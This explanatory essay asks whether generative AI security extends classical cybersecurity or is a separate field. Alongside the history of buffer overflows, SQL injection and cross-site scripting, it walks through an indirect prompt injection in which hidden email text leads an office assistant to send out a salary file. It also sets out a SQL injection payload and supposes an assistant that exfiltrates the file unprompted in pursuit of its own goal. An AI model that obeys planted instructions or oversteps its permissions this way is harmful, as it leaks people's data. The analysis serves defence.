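# Where classical cybersecurity ends and AI security begins: is generative AI a new layer or a separate concern?

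## What is disputed, and what does "AI security" mean?

Cybersecurity is the practice of protecting computer systems and their data from unauthorized access. It developed around conventional software, which follows rules that programmers write. In the 2020s, companies began to build products around language models, which work from patterns learned in training. Security specialists disagree about whether these models need a security discipline of their own. Some treat a model as one more part of a computer system, to be secured with the methods that already protect operating systems and web applications. Others think models fail in ways those methods cannot fix.

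The choice affects who does the work. EXIN, an examination institute for IT professionals, warns that a company which sets up AI security as a separate function ends up with parallel teams and tools, and gaps where the two programmes meet. It would prefer security departments to absorb AI as they absorbed cloud computing a decade ago. SC Media, a trade publication, warns instead that when existing teams inherit AI without changing their controls, parts of the system end up with no owner.

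### Terms

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker do something the system's owner does not permit. A threat model describes the attacker one is defending against. Bugcrowd, a security-testing company, builds threat models from the attacker's knowledge, position and goal. An attacker's knowledge may come from a complete copy of the model, or the attacker may only be able to send it queries. An attacker's position may allow typing into the system directly, planting text in a web page or email that the system will read later, or tampering with the system's parts before assembly.

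Engineers describe a computer system as a software stack, with hardware at the bottom, then the operating system, network services, and the applications that people use. Each level of the stack is a layer. It has a defined interface to the levels next to it, and engineers can repair it without rebuilding the others. For example, a browser maker can fix a bug in its browser without involving the processor's manufacturer.

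A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. It takes in a sequence of tokens, predicts the next one, adds it to the end and repeats. The initial input is called the prompt. In a commercial product, the prompt usually combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and any documents the request calls for into one sequence of tokens.

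By itself, a model only produces text. Developers surround it with ordinary software that watches for tool calls, which are outputs in a set format, and carries them out, for example by reading a file or sending an email. An agent is an AI system in which the model chooses actions and carries them out through tool calls. The AI component (the model) is distinct from the AI system (the whole product, with its code, data, tools and permissions), and the distinction matters because a weak component does not always make a weak system. In *On AI Security*, the security writer Bruce Schneier recommends a report arguing that security emerges from the whole system, so benchmark scores may not be able to measure it.

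### An assistant and a stranger's email

An AI assistant in an office worker's mail program might be able to read her email, search the company's files and send messages for her. She asks it to summarise her new mail and forward anything about building maintenance to a colleague. One of the new messages comes from a stranger. It opens harmlessly, but further down it contains an instruction, in white type on a white background, for the assistant to find the latest salary file and email it to an outside address.

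The software around the model builds a prompt from the developer's instructions, her request and the text of the messages, including the white type. The model continues that text. If all goes well, it produces a tool call that forwards the maintenance mail, and then a summary. If the attack works, it also produces a tool call to search the files for salaries. The software runs the search and adds the result to the prompt, and the model then produces another tool call that sends the file outside the company. Sander Schulhoff, who ran HackAPrompt, a competition that collected more than 600,000 attacks on language models, works through nearly the same case in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*. He adds that the assistant may also carry out the user's real request, so that nothing seems wrong.

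This is a prompt injection, an attack in which a model follows untrusted text as if it were an instruction. It is indirect because the text arrived in an email and the user never typed it. The developer Simon Willison (2024), who coined the term by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on databases, has complained that people keep using it to mean jailbreaking. By his definitions, quoted in *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, an injection requires an application that joins untrusted input to a developer's trusted prompt, whereas a jailbreak is an attempt to get past the safety filters inside the model, for instance by a user who wants instructions for a bomb.

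In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, but in the email case she is the victim, who loses the salary file. Some cases fall in between, where a user injects instructions into somebody else's application. In Lenny's Podcast's *Sander Schulhoff 2.0*, Schulhoff describes MathGPT, a website that had GPT-3 write code to solve a visitor's maths problem and then ran the code on the site's own server. A visitor got the model to write code that revealed the site's secret key for OpenAI's service.

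The terms "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" are not used uniformly. Pillar Security, a vendor, notes that two widely used reference lists, the OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications and MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI, both place jailbreaking under prompt injection. This grouping suits a catalogue because both attacks work through crafted input, but it hides a difference that matters to a buyer. Schulhoff argues that a jailbroken chatbot with no tools can do little harm that its user could not do with another chatbot. An agent hijacked through prompt injection, however, can use somebody else's permissions, and most of the dispute is about agents.

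### Three things that people call AI security

Schneier (2026), in *AI Security*, divides the subject into security *of* AI, security *with* AI and security *from* AI. He doesn't define these labels, but they have a natural reading in the office assistant example. Security of AI means stopping the stranger from taking over the assistant. Security with AI means using a model as a defender's tool, for example to flag the stranger's message or look for bugs in the mail program. Security from AI means protecting the company against what an AI system does, including when the assistant itself causes the trouble.

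The term "AI security" used to cover much less. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Security Priorities* that early work dealt mainly with poisoned training data and with inputs crafted to fool classifiers, programs that sort images or transactions into categories. Schulhoff's example from that period is a stop sign with tape placed so that a self-driving car fails to see it, though he knows of no real attack of this kind. Gekker and colleagues now use the term much more broadly, in a way that includes all of Schneier's senses. It covers guarding a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up), judging whether a model makes cyberattacks easier, improving defensive tools with AI, and containing agents that may be malicious.

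Other definitions of AI security are narrower. Cisco's *Comparing AI Application Security to Traditional Cybersecurity White Paper* limits the term to measures that protect AI systems from threats to their functioning or their data. For his argument, Schulhoff narrows it further to adversarial robustness, meaning how well a model or system resists deliberate attempts to trick it. Some of the dispute is therefore about definitions, because people who say AI security is nothing new may mean the security of the whole product, including its servers and passwords, while those who disagree may mean only the security of the model.

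Once the terms are defined, a dispute remains over security of AI. Hardly anyone doubts that a defender who uses a model to search for bugs is doing cybersecurity. Agents have more recently brought security from AI into the dispute. Gekker and colleagues argue that a system which can plan, carry out many steps and change its surroundings extends cybersecurity beyond preventing software compromise to managing the agent's behaviour and authority. Their agenda includes threat models for AI systems that attack the infrastructure they run on.

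### The positions

The layer view holds that generative AI is a new layer of the stack and that defenders should secure it by extending what they already do. Its plainest official statement is *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, published in August 2023 by Christine Lai and Jonathan Spring of CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. They write that "AI is a type of software system" and that developers should start by applying the practices they already have. They concede that some problems are specific to AI. For example, they say inputs that force a model to misclassify differ in practice from older ways of getting past a filter, even if the idea is similar. But they give these problems lower priority than ordinary ones, because an attacker who wants to change a model's output can also do so by breaking into an unpatched server.

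Unlike most people in this debate, CISA has no product to sell. In *Why AI Security Is Just Application Security*, Viswanath Chirravuri (2026), who works for the security vendor Thales, takes the layer view further than CISA does. He wants companies to stop treating AI security as a separate field, because it involves the same questions application security has always involved: whether the input deserves trust, whether each part has only the access it needs, and whether anyone can prove where things came from. Despite the "just" in his title, he makes the large concession that a system which behaves differently from one run to the next is new, and that securing agents breaks many of the rules older tools rely on.

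Someone can call AI a "layer" without supporting the layer view. Jeetu Patel of Cisco told TechSpective's *Why AI Is the New Cybersecurity Battleground* that companies are building predictable applications on "a layer of the stack which is inherently unpredictable", then asked for a new common foundation of security across all models and agents. Cisco's white paper similarly calls AI applications fundamentally software but concludes that they need purpose-built defences, one of which Cisco sells.

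According to the separate-domain view, AI systems fail in ways that call for a security discipline of their own. Schulhoff's version, "you can patch a bug, but you can't patch a brain", has become a slogan. SC Media gives the more general reason that network tools, identity controls and code scanners don't inspect a model's behaviour during a legitimate session. In the email case, the model's behaviour went wrong even though the stranger's message was ordinary network traffic, the assistant was logged in with valid permissions, and there may have been no faulty code for a scanner to find.

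Schulhoff has his own stake, since he sells courses in AI security and his team sells red-teaming, which means attacking a client's system to find its weaknesses. He also separates the two fields less sharply than the slogan suggests. In the podcast interview he says that only AI researchers can solve the problem in the long term, but that for now only cybersecurity professionals can do anything about it, by restricting what AI systems can access. He also reports that most of the prompt-injection vulnerabilities he sees come from poor conventional practice. Coming from someone who sells AI security, that is good evidence for the layer view, at least as a guide to what a company should do first.

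Gekker and colleagues write that AI security is "not simply an extension of traditional cybersecurity", but they want it to build on existing methods and add new ones only where a risk specific to AI requires them. They come from RAND, the AI security company Irregular and several other organisations. They disclose that their recommendations could enlarge the market for what Irregular sells, and RAND sent the paper to independent reviewers partly for that reason.

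Everyone quoted here agrees that permissions and sound ordinary engineering matter, and that something about models is new. They disagree about what is left when the ordinary work is done. Lai and Spring think whatever is left comes second. That was easier to say in 2023, when their examples were cars that misread a road course and objects hidden from security cameras. In the email case, the salary file can still go out when nothing else in the company is broken, even if the servers are fully up to date and the passwords are strong. A defender of the layer view has to answer that letting the assistant send company files to strangers was itself the ordinary mistake. That answer is fair if the company can stop the assistant from doing this and still find it useful.

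### Five tests of the word "layer"

Whether generative AI is a "layer" is partly a factual question. The older layers of the stack had interfaces, could be repaired and did not act on their own initiative. A language model may resemble them in some of these respects but not others. For example, it might be impossible to repair but easy to contain, which would best fit the mixed view.

1. Can the system keep instructions apart from data? The ideal is an instruction-data boundary, an enforced separation between what a system must carry out and what it must only process. The office assistant has to obey its user and merely read the stranger, but the model receives both as one run of tokens. Schulhoff (2024), in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, places the root of prompt injection here, in current architectures that cannot tell the developer's instructions from other input. With a reliable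 boundary, a model would have the sort of interface that a layer needs.

2. Can engineers find a flaw and repair it? In conventional software they look for the faulty lines, change them and test the result. If the assistant falls for the stranger's white type, its developer can train the model to ignore that message. What counts is whether the next message, in different words, then fails as well, and whether anyone can know this before an attacker tries it.

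3. Can the rest of the system contain a failure? Security engineers have long assumed that parts will fail, and they limit the damage through least privilege, the principle that a component gets only the permissions its task requires. They also use deterministic controls, safeguards in ordinary code that follow fixed rules whatever the model produces. The mail program could refuse to send any company file to an outside address until the user clicks to approve it. For a system like MathGPT, Schulhoff says that running the generated code in an isolated container solves the problem completely. An assistant is harder, because reading strangers' mail and sending messages is its job.

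4. Does the component act only as its users and attackers direct it? A database does not decide to mail out its contents. Suppose there were no stranger and no white type, and the assistant sent the salary file anyway, as a step towards some goal it was pursuing. A threat model that looks for an attacker outside the system would miss this, since the only party at fault is a component that the company installed and trusted.

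5. Do existing security procedures work on it? Defenders rely on shared routines for naming flaws, testing products, listing their parts and responding to incidents. Lai and Spring want AI developers to join those routines. They ask for entries in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and for models and their data to appear in the lists of components that accompany software. It is not obvious what a CVE entry for the email case should name: the model that followed the stranger's sentence, the mail program that carried out the tool call, or the company's decision to let one assistant do both jobs.

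## Did vulnerabilities really move up the software stack?

The view that generative AI is a new layer rests on a history of attackers moving up the software stack. Much of that history is accurate, but the best-known data for it come from two reports by one training organisation, and attackers never stopped targeting the lower layers. In the usual account, attackers in the 1990s and early 2000s broke into operating systems and network services. Vendors hardened those, so attackers moved up to applications, and developers eventually learned to harden applications too. If this account is right, a company that puts a language model on top of its applications is adding one more layer to a stack it already knows how to protect.

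### How a buffer overflow works

The classic way to break into an operating system or a network service was a buffer overflow. A buffer is a stretch of memory that a program sets aside for incoming data. Suppose a network service written in C, the language of most operating systems, sets aside 64 bytes for a username. C does not check whether the name fits in that space.

1. The service calls a function to read the username. The processor notes where to resume afterwards by storing a return address in an area of memory called the stack. The 64-byte buffer sits in the same area, close to that address.
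2. The attacker sends 200 bytes. The first 64 fill the buffer, and the rest spill over whatever lies next to it, including the return address.
3. The attacker has composed those bytes with care. They begin with machine code, and the ones that land on the return address hold the location of the buffer itself.
4. The function finishes. The processor reads the return address, jumps to the buffer and runs the attacker's code with all the privileges of the service.

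The attacker needs no password, because the overflow happens before the service checks one. A worm is a program that repeats these steps automatically from every machine it takes over. Code Red in 2001 and Slammer and Blaster in 2003 all spread through overflows in Microsoft software. The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, included the services that all three exploited in its yearly lists of the worst vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *The 2005 SANS Top 20 Internet Security Vulnerabilities* (2005).

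The username was data, but the processor ran it as instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, treats this confusion as a recurring problem in security. He also finds it in SQL injection and cross-site scripting, two attacks on web applications.

Engineers developed several defences. With non-executable memory, the processor will not run instructions from a region that the operating system has marked as data, so the code in the username buffer cannot run. Attackers responded by pointing the return address at fragments of code already in the program and stringing them together. Address randomisation makes that harder because the operating system loads the program and its libraries at different addresses each time, and an attacker who guesses wrong usually crashes the service. Attackers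 usually get round this by finding a second bug that leaks an address.

Memory-safe languages such as Java, Python and Rust go further by removing the bug itself. A program in one of these languages checks each write against the size of the buffer and stops with an error if the data don't fit. This only protects code written in these languages, and operating systems and browsers still contain a lot of C and C++. Some processors now help protect that older code. David C mentions ARM's Memory Tagging Extension, which labels memory and enforces the labels.

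Non-executable memory and address randomisation made bugs much harder to exploit but did not remove them. An operating system vendor could apply these defences to a great many programs at once, with little or no change to the programs' code. This is a large part of why the operating system was a good layer to defend.

### What SANS reported in 2005 and 2009

In November 2005 SANS announced that attackers were now targeting applications. For the previous five years, it said, most attacks had targeted operating systems such as Windows and Unix and Internet services such as web and mail servers. ESJ's *Attackers Shift Exploits to Applications* lists databases and media players among the new targets, along with backup software and antivirus programs, which companies had bought for protection.

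Alan Paller, the director of research at SANS, blamed the lack of automatic patching for popular applications. "Security has been set back nearly six years in the past 18 months", he wrote in an email that CRN's *Hackers Hitting Popular Apps* quotes. Six years earlier, operating system vendors had not patched automatically either. They then began to, which protected nearly everybody, including people who knew nothing about security. Among the new targets, only antivirus software had automatic patching, Paller said in Nextgov's *Internet security 'back to the Stone Age'* (2005).

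A slow patch was dangerous because attackers were quick. CRN cites a study by Gerhard Eschelbeck of Qualys, a company that scans its clients' systems for vulnerabilities. The study, released that November, found that 80% of exploits occurred within 19 days of a critical flaw's disclosure. John Pescatore, an analyst at Gartner, agreed that Windows had improved and that this was partly why attackers were looking elsewhere. He said the termites had stopped eating the bottom floor of the house and were now eating the top one. The timing fits his explanation, since Microsoft had shipped a large security update for Windows XP in 2004 that added non-executable memory and pushed users to turn on automatic updates.

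Still, the 2005 list is weak evidence that vulnerabilities moved up the stack. Experts ranked the flaws, and SANS had just changed the rules. TaoSecurity's *The Good and the Bad About the New SANS Top 20* (2005) points out that earlier editions had ten places for Windows and ten for Unix, so an application flaw could get in only under one of these operating systems. The new edition had a section for applications that run on several systems. It also dropped older flaws and, ESJ notes, covered only about the last 18 months. These changes would have brought more application flaws onto the list even if attackers had changed nothing. Another new section covered flaws in router operating systems, which are well below applications in the stack.

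Ira Winkler, a security consultant, told CRN that, according to US Defense Department studies, patchable flaws accounted for only 30% of hacking and poorly configured systems for the other 70%. If he was right, Paller had explained a change in only the smaller share of hacking.

SANS had much better data in 2009. TippingPoint supplied attack records from intrusion prevention systems at 6,000 organisations, and Qualys scanned nine million computers for vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *SANS outlines the top cyber security risks*. The records ran from March to August 2009. Qualys' *Top Risks Report Provides Unprecedented View of Security Attacks* (2009) reports that web applications drew more than 60% of all attack attempts on the Internet in these records. About 80% of the vulnerabilities were in web and other applications, according to ASIS International's *Emphasizing App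 Security*.

Large organisations took at least twice as long to patch programs such as PDF readers and media players as to patch operating systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *IT security priorities all wrong, according to SANS* reports SANS's complaint that the bigger risk was getting less attention than the smaller one. Attackers exploited these programs in combination with web applications. They broke into a badly written website, planted an exploit there for visitors' unpatched software, and then worked their way from a visitor's computer into her employer's network. Ullrich (2009), in *SANS releases new Cyber Security Risk Report*, calls this combination frequent and adds that operating system patching had become "pretty robust".

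These figures also have limits. TippingPoint, Qualys and SANS all sold things that a worried company might buy. The 60% is also a share of attempts, so a tool that tries one trick on a thousand web forms adds a thousand attempts even if none of them works. Even so, two separate kinds of data, from attacks and from scans, show that the move into applications was real by 2009, and so does the difference in patching speed.

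### Cross-site scripting

The two most common attacks on web applications in the 2009 data were SQL injection and cross-site scripting. In SQL injection, text that a visitor types into a form becomes part of a command to the site's database.

In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a website to send the attacker's script to other visitors. Scripts are small programs in a web page that the browser runs, and a tag in angle brackets marks where each one begins. An online shop might show customers' reviews on its pages. If someone posts a "review" that consists of such a tag and a script, and the shop puts it into the page unchanged, the next customer's browser can't distinguish the script from the shop's own, so it runs it. The script can then do whatever the customer can do on that site, such as change her delivery address, and it can often copy the token that keeps her logged in.

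As a basic fix, the site replaces characters such as the opening angle bracket with codes that mean "display this character here" before it inserts the review. The browser then shows the tag as text instead of running it. A developer who has to remember this on every page will forget it somewhere, so modern web frameworks do it by default. This helped more than advice could, because a developer in a hurry now has to do extra work to create the vulnerability.

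### Why attackers moved up

Paller's account of patching explains why the operating system became less attractive to attackers, but it does not fully explain why applications became so attractive. Web applications give outsiders a route to a company's most valuable asset, its database. The company can put the database behind a firewall, but its web shop has to be open to customers and has permission to query the database.

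Applications also have many more authors than operating systems do. When Microsoft fixed Windows, it fixed it for everyone who accepted the update. ASIS International reports that by 2009, attackers were increasingly targeting programs that companies had commissioned for themselves, for accounting, card payments or personnel records. Each of these programs had only one customer, so nobody sent out patches for them. Paller added that it was often unclear who was responsible for such a program. The IT manager looked after the operating system, while the sales or personnel department had ordered the application and largely ran it. Some 17 years later, SC Media made nearly the same complaint when it warned about AI systems with parts that have no owner.

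A developer who built a web shop in 2003 and pasted reviews straight into the page was repeating the mistake of the C programmer with the username, but would have had little reason to recognise it. The languages and symptoms were different, and the older lesson had reached the people who write operating systems, but different people were building web shops. The industry therefore repeated at scale a mistake it had already understood. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for application security, has ranked the main risks to web applications since 2003. Injection was sixth in the first edition and then moved around the top three places, according to Oftendal and Baars in *SQL Injection Isn't Dead Yet*.

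This mechanism fits the layer view well. Companies are now giving language models access to mail and files, the models read text from strangers, and many of the people building these products have never worked in security. If the mechanism is general, AI products should now be repeating what happened in 2003.

### Schneier's third wave

Another prediction from the same period was that attacks would move elsewhere. Schneier (2000), in *Semantic Attacks*, sorted network attacks into three waves, a scheme he credits to the military theorist Martin Libicki. The first wave was physical and targeted computers, wires and electronics. The second was syntactic and targeted the operating logic of computers and networks. Schneier placed nearly every security alert of the previous decade in this second wave. Buffer overflows and cross-site scripting are both syntactic, so under this scheme the whole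 move from operating systems to applications takes place within the second wave.

He expected the third wave, semantic attacks, to be the most serious. These attacks exploit the way people assign meaning to what they read. In his example, on 25 August 2000, the press release distributor Internet Wire received a forged email, apparently from the company Emulex, saying that its chief executive had resigned and that it would restate its earnings. Every computer involved worked as designed, but Internet Wire published the news without checking its source or accuracy, and financial news services passed it on. Emulex's share price fell from $113 to $43, erasing about $2.5 billion of market value until the hoax was exposed.

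The example doesn't fit his argument perfectly, because an ordinary technical fix, requiring a digital signature, would have stopped the Internet Wire forgery at the first step. Schneier replies that signatures and similar tools are not enough, because attackers target the point where a person meets the computer, and any solution has to deal with the person. This seems right in general, since a signature proves who sent a statement but doesn't stop an honest-looking sender from lying.

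So Schneier expected attackers to target the reader rather than another layer of software. He thought machines could be victims too, and noted that the people who lost most in the Emulex hoax had preprogrammed sell orders. But the programs he had in mind took in a few rigid values, such as a share price, and had no common sense to judge them with. A language model is an odd case for his scheme because it is both the reader and a piece of software that somebody installed. The stranger's email to the office assistant works by what its words mean, as the Emulex email did, and contains no oversized username or script tag.

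### The old flaws are still here

MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks cross-site scripting first and SQL injection second, up one place. MITRE is the non-profit organisation that maintains the standard catalogue of software weaknesses, and it publishes this ranking every year. The usual account, however, ends with developers getting applications under control. David C gives that account of SQL injection in a piece published on 8 December 2025, days before the ranking. He writes that it peaked around 2010 and, after a decade of breaches and better defaults, is "now rarely seen in websites".

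The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the two are counting different things. MITRE works from CVE records, which describe flaws in products that somebody distributes. A flaw in an obscure plug-in adds one record, as does a flaw in a program on a million machines, while a bank that finds a hole in its own website normally adds none. OWASP's data comes closer to what David C describes. For OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), testing companies contributed data on more than 2.8 million applications, and OWASP looked at the share of applications with at least one flaw of a given kind. Injection fell from third place to fifth. The category has included cross-site scripting since 2021, as heise's *Awareness for Web Security* explains, so its rank is a poor guide to SQL injection alone. However, OWASP describes SQL injection as low in frequency and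 high in impact.

David C is therefore probably right about websites, but "rarely" is too strong for software products. Oftendal and Baars count 2,159 SQL injection flaws among the 29,065 vulnerabilities recorded in 2023, or about 7%, though they also see a decline in what testers report. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) reports that the yearly count of records rose by almost 1,000 for SQL injection and by more than 3,000 for cross-site scripting. MITRE cautions against reading much into these increases, since there were more records of every kind and the previous year's data had gaps.

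Memory flaws have not gone away either. The table shows selected entries from MITRE's ranking. The last column gives the number of flaws that also appear in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities.

| Weakness | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2024 | Exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| SQL injection | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Out-of-bounds write (data written outside a buffer) | 5 | 2 | 12 |
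| Use after free (memory used after its release) | 7 | 8 | 14 |
| Out-of-bounds read | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Operating system command injection | 9 | 7 | 20 |
| Classic buffer overflow | 11 | none | 0 |
| Stack-based buffer overflow | 14 | none | 4 |
| Heap-based buffer overflow | 16 | none | 6 |

The three overflow entries at the bottom are new to the list only because MITRE stopped folding narrow categories into broader ones, not because overflows made a comeback. In the last column, the six kinds of memory flaw total 39 exploited cases, assuming no case appears under two headings, compared with 11 for cross-site scripting and SQL injection combined. These numbers are small, and CISA can list only the attacks it hears about, but they don't fit the claim that attackers abandoned memory flaws for web application flaws.

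They also don't show that the repairs failed. Because of the repairs, attackers need much more skill to exploit an overflow today than they did in 2001, when a single packet could be enough. Some attackers can still do it.

Winkler's 70% figure still holds up, too. Neither of the top two entries in OWASP's 2025 list is an exotic technical flaw. The first is broken access control, where an application lets users do things they have no right to do, and the second is misconfiguration, which was fifth in 2021.

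### MOVEit

A rare flaw can still do enormous damage. Organisations use Progress's MOVEit Transfer to send each other large files. From 27 May 2023, a ransomware gang called CL0P exploited a previously unknown SQL injection flaw in it, according to CISA and the FBI's *#StopRansomware*. The gang used the flaw to install a web shell, a small program that gives an attacker remote control through the web server, and took data from the underlying databases. The gang may have made as much as $100 million from the campaign, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA and FBI Urge Renewed Effort to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws*.

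CISA's *Secure by Design Alert* reports that this one defect affected thousands of organisations. Most were exposed because they had bought the same product to transfer files they cared about, not because they had written faulty code. A count of vulnerable websites would therefore not have shown the danger.

CISA and FBI's *Eliminating SQL Injection Vulnerabilities in Software* notes that the database MySQL has offered prepared statements, which prevent SQL injection by keeping a visitor's text out of the command, since 2004. David C dates the peak of SQL injection to 2010, and the MOVEit attack came in 2023. SQL injection is the layer view's best example of a solved problem, yet the solution took about two decades to reach most developers and still hasn't reached all of them.

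### Attacks also moved down

The 2009 study contains a counterexample to its headline finding. Qualys reports that over the six months, more than 90% of the recorded attacks on Microsoft's systems targeted a single buffer overflow, which the Conficker worm used to spread. Microsoft had released a patch for it in October 2008, months before the study began. This need not contradict Ullrich, who found that operating system patching was robust. If most computers install a patch but a few million don't, patching rates look good and the worm still spreads widely.

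Researchers have since found vulnerabilities below the operating system, in the hardware. Memory chips store each bit as a tiny electric charge, in rows packed close together. In 2014, a group from Carnegie Mellon University and Intel showed that a program that rapidly and repeatedly reads one row can make the neighbouring rows leak charge until some of their bits flip, an effect known as Rowhammer. The program can therefore change memory it has no permission to write to, even when the software has no bugs. The next year, researchers at Google used Rowhammer to take full control of a computer from an ordinary program.

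Spectre, which several teams disclosed in January 2018, exploits a technique processors use to save time. When a program reaches a branch, the processor predicts which way it will go and starts work on that path. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the work leaves traces in the cache, a small store of recently used data. An attacker can cause a wrong prediction that makes the processor access secret data, then recover the secret by timing how quickly the processor reads various parts of memory.

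Both attacks have mostly stayed in research papers, with little public evidence that criminals use them. By contrast, in 2018 the security company ESET found LoJax, a piece of firmware malware, in use against real targets. Firmware is the software inside a computer's chips that runs before the operating system starts, so malicious code there can survive a complete reinstallation of the system.

Attackers move down the stack for much the same reason they moved up it. Once the operating system is hard to break, the layers above and below it become more attractive targets. The mechanism behind the SANS findings implies that attackers will move to whichever layer is weak and useful to them, and in 2005 that happened to be the one above the operating system.

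No patch fully fixes Spectre in processors people already own. Vendors published partial defences, some of which slowed computers, and changed later designs. Yet no one concluded that processors had stopped being a layer of the stack or needed their own security profession. People who argue that AI is a separate domain because its flaws resist patching need to explain why the same argument doesn't apply to processors. One answer might be that Spectre is difficult to exploit and leaks data slowly, whereas an email that hides instructions to an AI in white type is easy to write.

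### What the pattern can predict about AI

Some forecasts seem fairly safe. People who build products on language models will repeat old mistakes, because web developers did so under similar conditions, with new tools, a rush to market and unclear ownership. Attackers will prefer AI products that read strangers' text and have valuable permissions. A good fix, if someone finds one, will spread slowly until it becomes the default in developers' tools. Older flaws in the servers and databases around the model will stay profitable to exploit throughout, and Lai and Spring's advice fits this part of the history best.

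The history offers much less evidence that a good fix exists. Buffer overflows and cross-site scripting became manageable because processors and browsers follow exact rules about what counts as an instruction, which let engineers find a place where the machine itself could keep data and instructions apart. Expecting the same success with language models means generalizing only from the cases that worked out. The Emulex hoax is part of the same history, and 25 years later nobody has a comparable fix for readers who believe a forged press release. Internet Wire could have protected itself by phoning Emulex before publishing, but that rule only restricts what readers may do with a text and doesn't make them less gullible.

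## Is prompt injection the same kind of flaw as SQL injection?

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, which has a complete fix. If the two are the same kind of flaw, that supports the layer view, because engineers only have to find the equivalent fix for language models and get developers to use it. Both attacks are possible because developers join trusted and untrusted text into a single string, but a database processes that string in SQL injection and a language model processes it in prompt injection.

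### A query and its repair

SQL is the language in which programs send questions and commands to a database. CERT.at's *Don't say "Jehova" to an LLM* (2025), an essay from Austria's national computer emergency response team, uses a query that looks up a restaurant's address:

```
select street from restaurants where name = 'Zur Post'
```

The quote marks show the database where the name begins and ends. A careless website builds this query by taking the text up to the opening quote mark, adding whatever the visitor typed, and adding a closing quote mark. That works for "Zur Post". It fails for "Fred's Pizza", because the database takes the apostrophe for the end of the name and can't parse the rest. An attacker causes the same confusion on purpose, by typing this instead of a name:

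```
x' union select password from users where name = 'admin
```

The website joins the pieces and sends the database this:

```
select street from restaurants where name = 'x' union select password from users where name = 'admin'
```

The word "union" combines the results of two queries. The database finds no restaurant named x and returns the administrator's password in place of a street.

One defence is escaping, which means rewriting each quote mark in the visitor's text so that the database reads it as part of the name. This works if the developer does it correctly in every query. A parameterised query, or prepared statement, removes the need for it:

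```
select street from restaurants where name = ?
```

1. The website sends this template by itself. The database parses it and settles what it will do, which is to compare one value with the names in the table and return the matching street.
2. The website sends the visitor's text separately, as the value.
3. The database makes the comparison. Parsing is already over, so a quote mark is now a character like any other. The attacker has searched for a restaurant with a very strange name, and there isn't one.

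A developer can know that a parameterised query works without testing it, even for inputs that nobody has thought of yet. It protects a site when visitors enter a value such as a name, but it can't help if the site asks them to write the query itself.

### The same mistake with a prompt

The software around the office assistant builds its prompt in much the same way:

```
Summarise the new mail. Forward anything about building maintenance to Tom. The messages are: [messages]
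```

The software replaces the last part with the text of the emails, including the stranger's white text. The stranger doesn't need a quote mark to break out of the data, because no boundary separates the data from the instructions. Instructions to a language model are ordinary sentences, like most of what people write in emails, so the software has no special characters to escape. CERT.at points out that a filter can recognise Python or SQL, whereas almost any English text could be an instruction to a model.

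Simon Willison named prompt injection on 12 September 2022 in the blog post *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Riley Goodside had just shown that an application which asked GPT-3 to translate a text into French would do something else if the text told it to ignore the directions above. Willison recognised the practice of joining instructions and untrusted text into one string, which web developers had learned to avoid in SQL queries.

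Developers can now send their own instructions, the user's request and outside documents to a model in separate fields, which resembles a parameterised query. The provider's software then joins the fields into one sequence of tokens, with special tokens marking whose text comes next. A careful provider can prevent outsiders from entering those special tokens, but this does not fully separate instructions from data. A database finishes parsing a parameterised query before the visitor's text arrives, while a language model has no stage at which it finishes reading instructions and starts reading data. It processes the user's request and a stranger's email in the same calculation, which produces the tool call. CERT.at's author has not seen an equivalent of the prepared statement for language models.

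The special tokens have some effect, but apparently less than a text's writing style. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured this with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state and estimate which role, such as user or tool, the model assigns to each token. They trained the probes on identical text under different labels, so the probes could learn only the effect of the label. They then labelled real users' messages as tool output. In four open models, the probes still rated these messages as 76% to 88% user text and at most 20% tool output.

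This confusion also predicts which attacks work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, Ye and colleagues found that the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the model registered the injected command least strongly as user text, and 70% of the time when it did so most strongly. The models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the largest commercial ones. It suggests that a label in the prompt is one of several clues the model weighs, and an attacker controls most of the others.

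### Why the NCSC calls the comparison dangerous

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) accepts that the two attacks look alike but objects to the comparison because it leads people to expect a similar fix. A security team that has dealt with SQL injection will look for the equivalent of the parameterised query, perhaps buy a product that claims to provide it, and consider the matter closed. He thinks prompt injection may never have such a fix. He wants teams to treat it as a residual risk, one that remains after all chosen safeguards are in place, and not to use a language model where they can't tolerate that risk. He still bases his forecast on SQL injection, though, and fears a similar wave of breaches with generative AI.

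His technical reason is that a model doesn't distinguish data from instructions and only predicts the next token. As he states it, this argument is incomplete, because computer memory doesn't distinguish them either, yet engineers can still label regions of it as non-executable. That label works because a processor performs a distinct operation to fetch its next instruction, and the hardware can check the label during that operation. A language model has no separate operation for following instructions. The stranger's words would affect a tool call through the same arithmetic by which they affect a harmless summary. Engineers can label the words, as several groups have done, but there is no step at which the hardware or software could check the label and block an instruction.

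David C would rather call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone else leads into using its privileges on their behalf. Norm Hardy described the original case in 1988, from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its Fortran compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the customers' bills. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file for its debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the bills.

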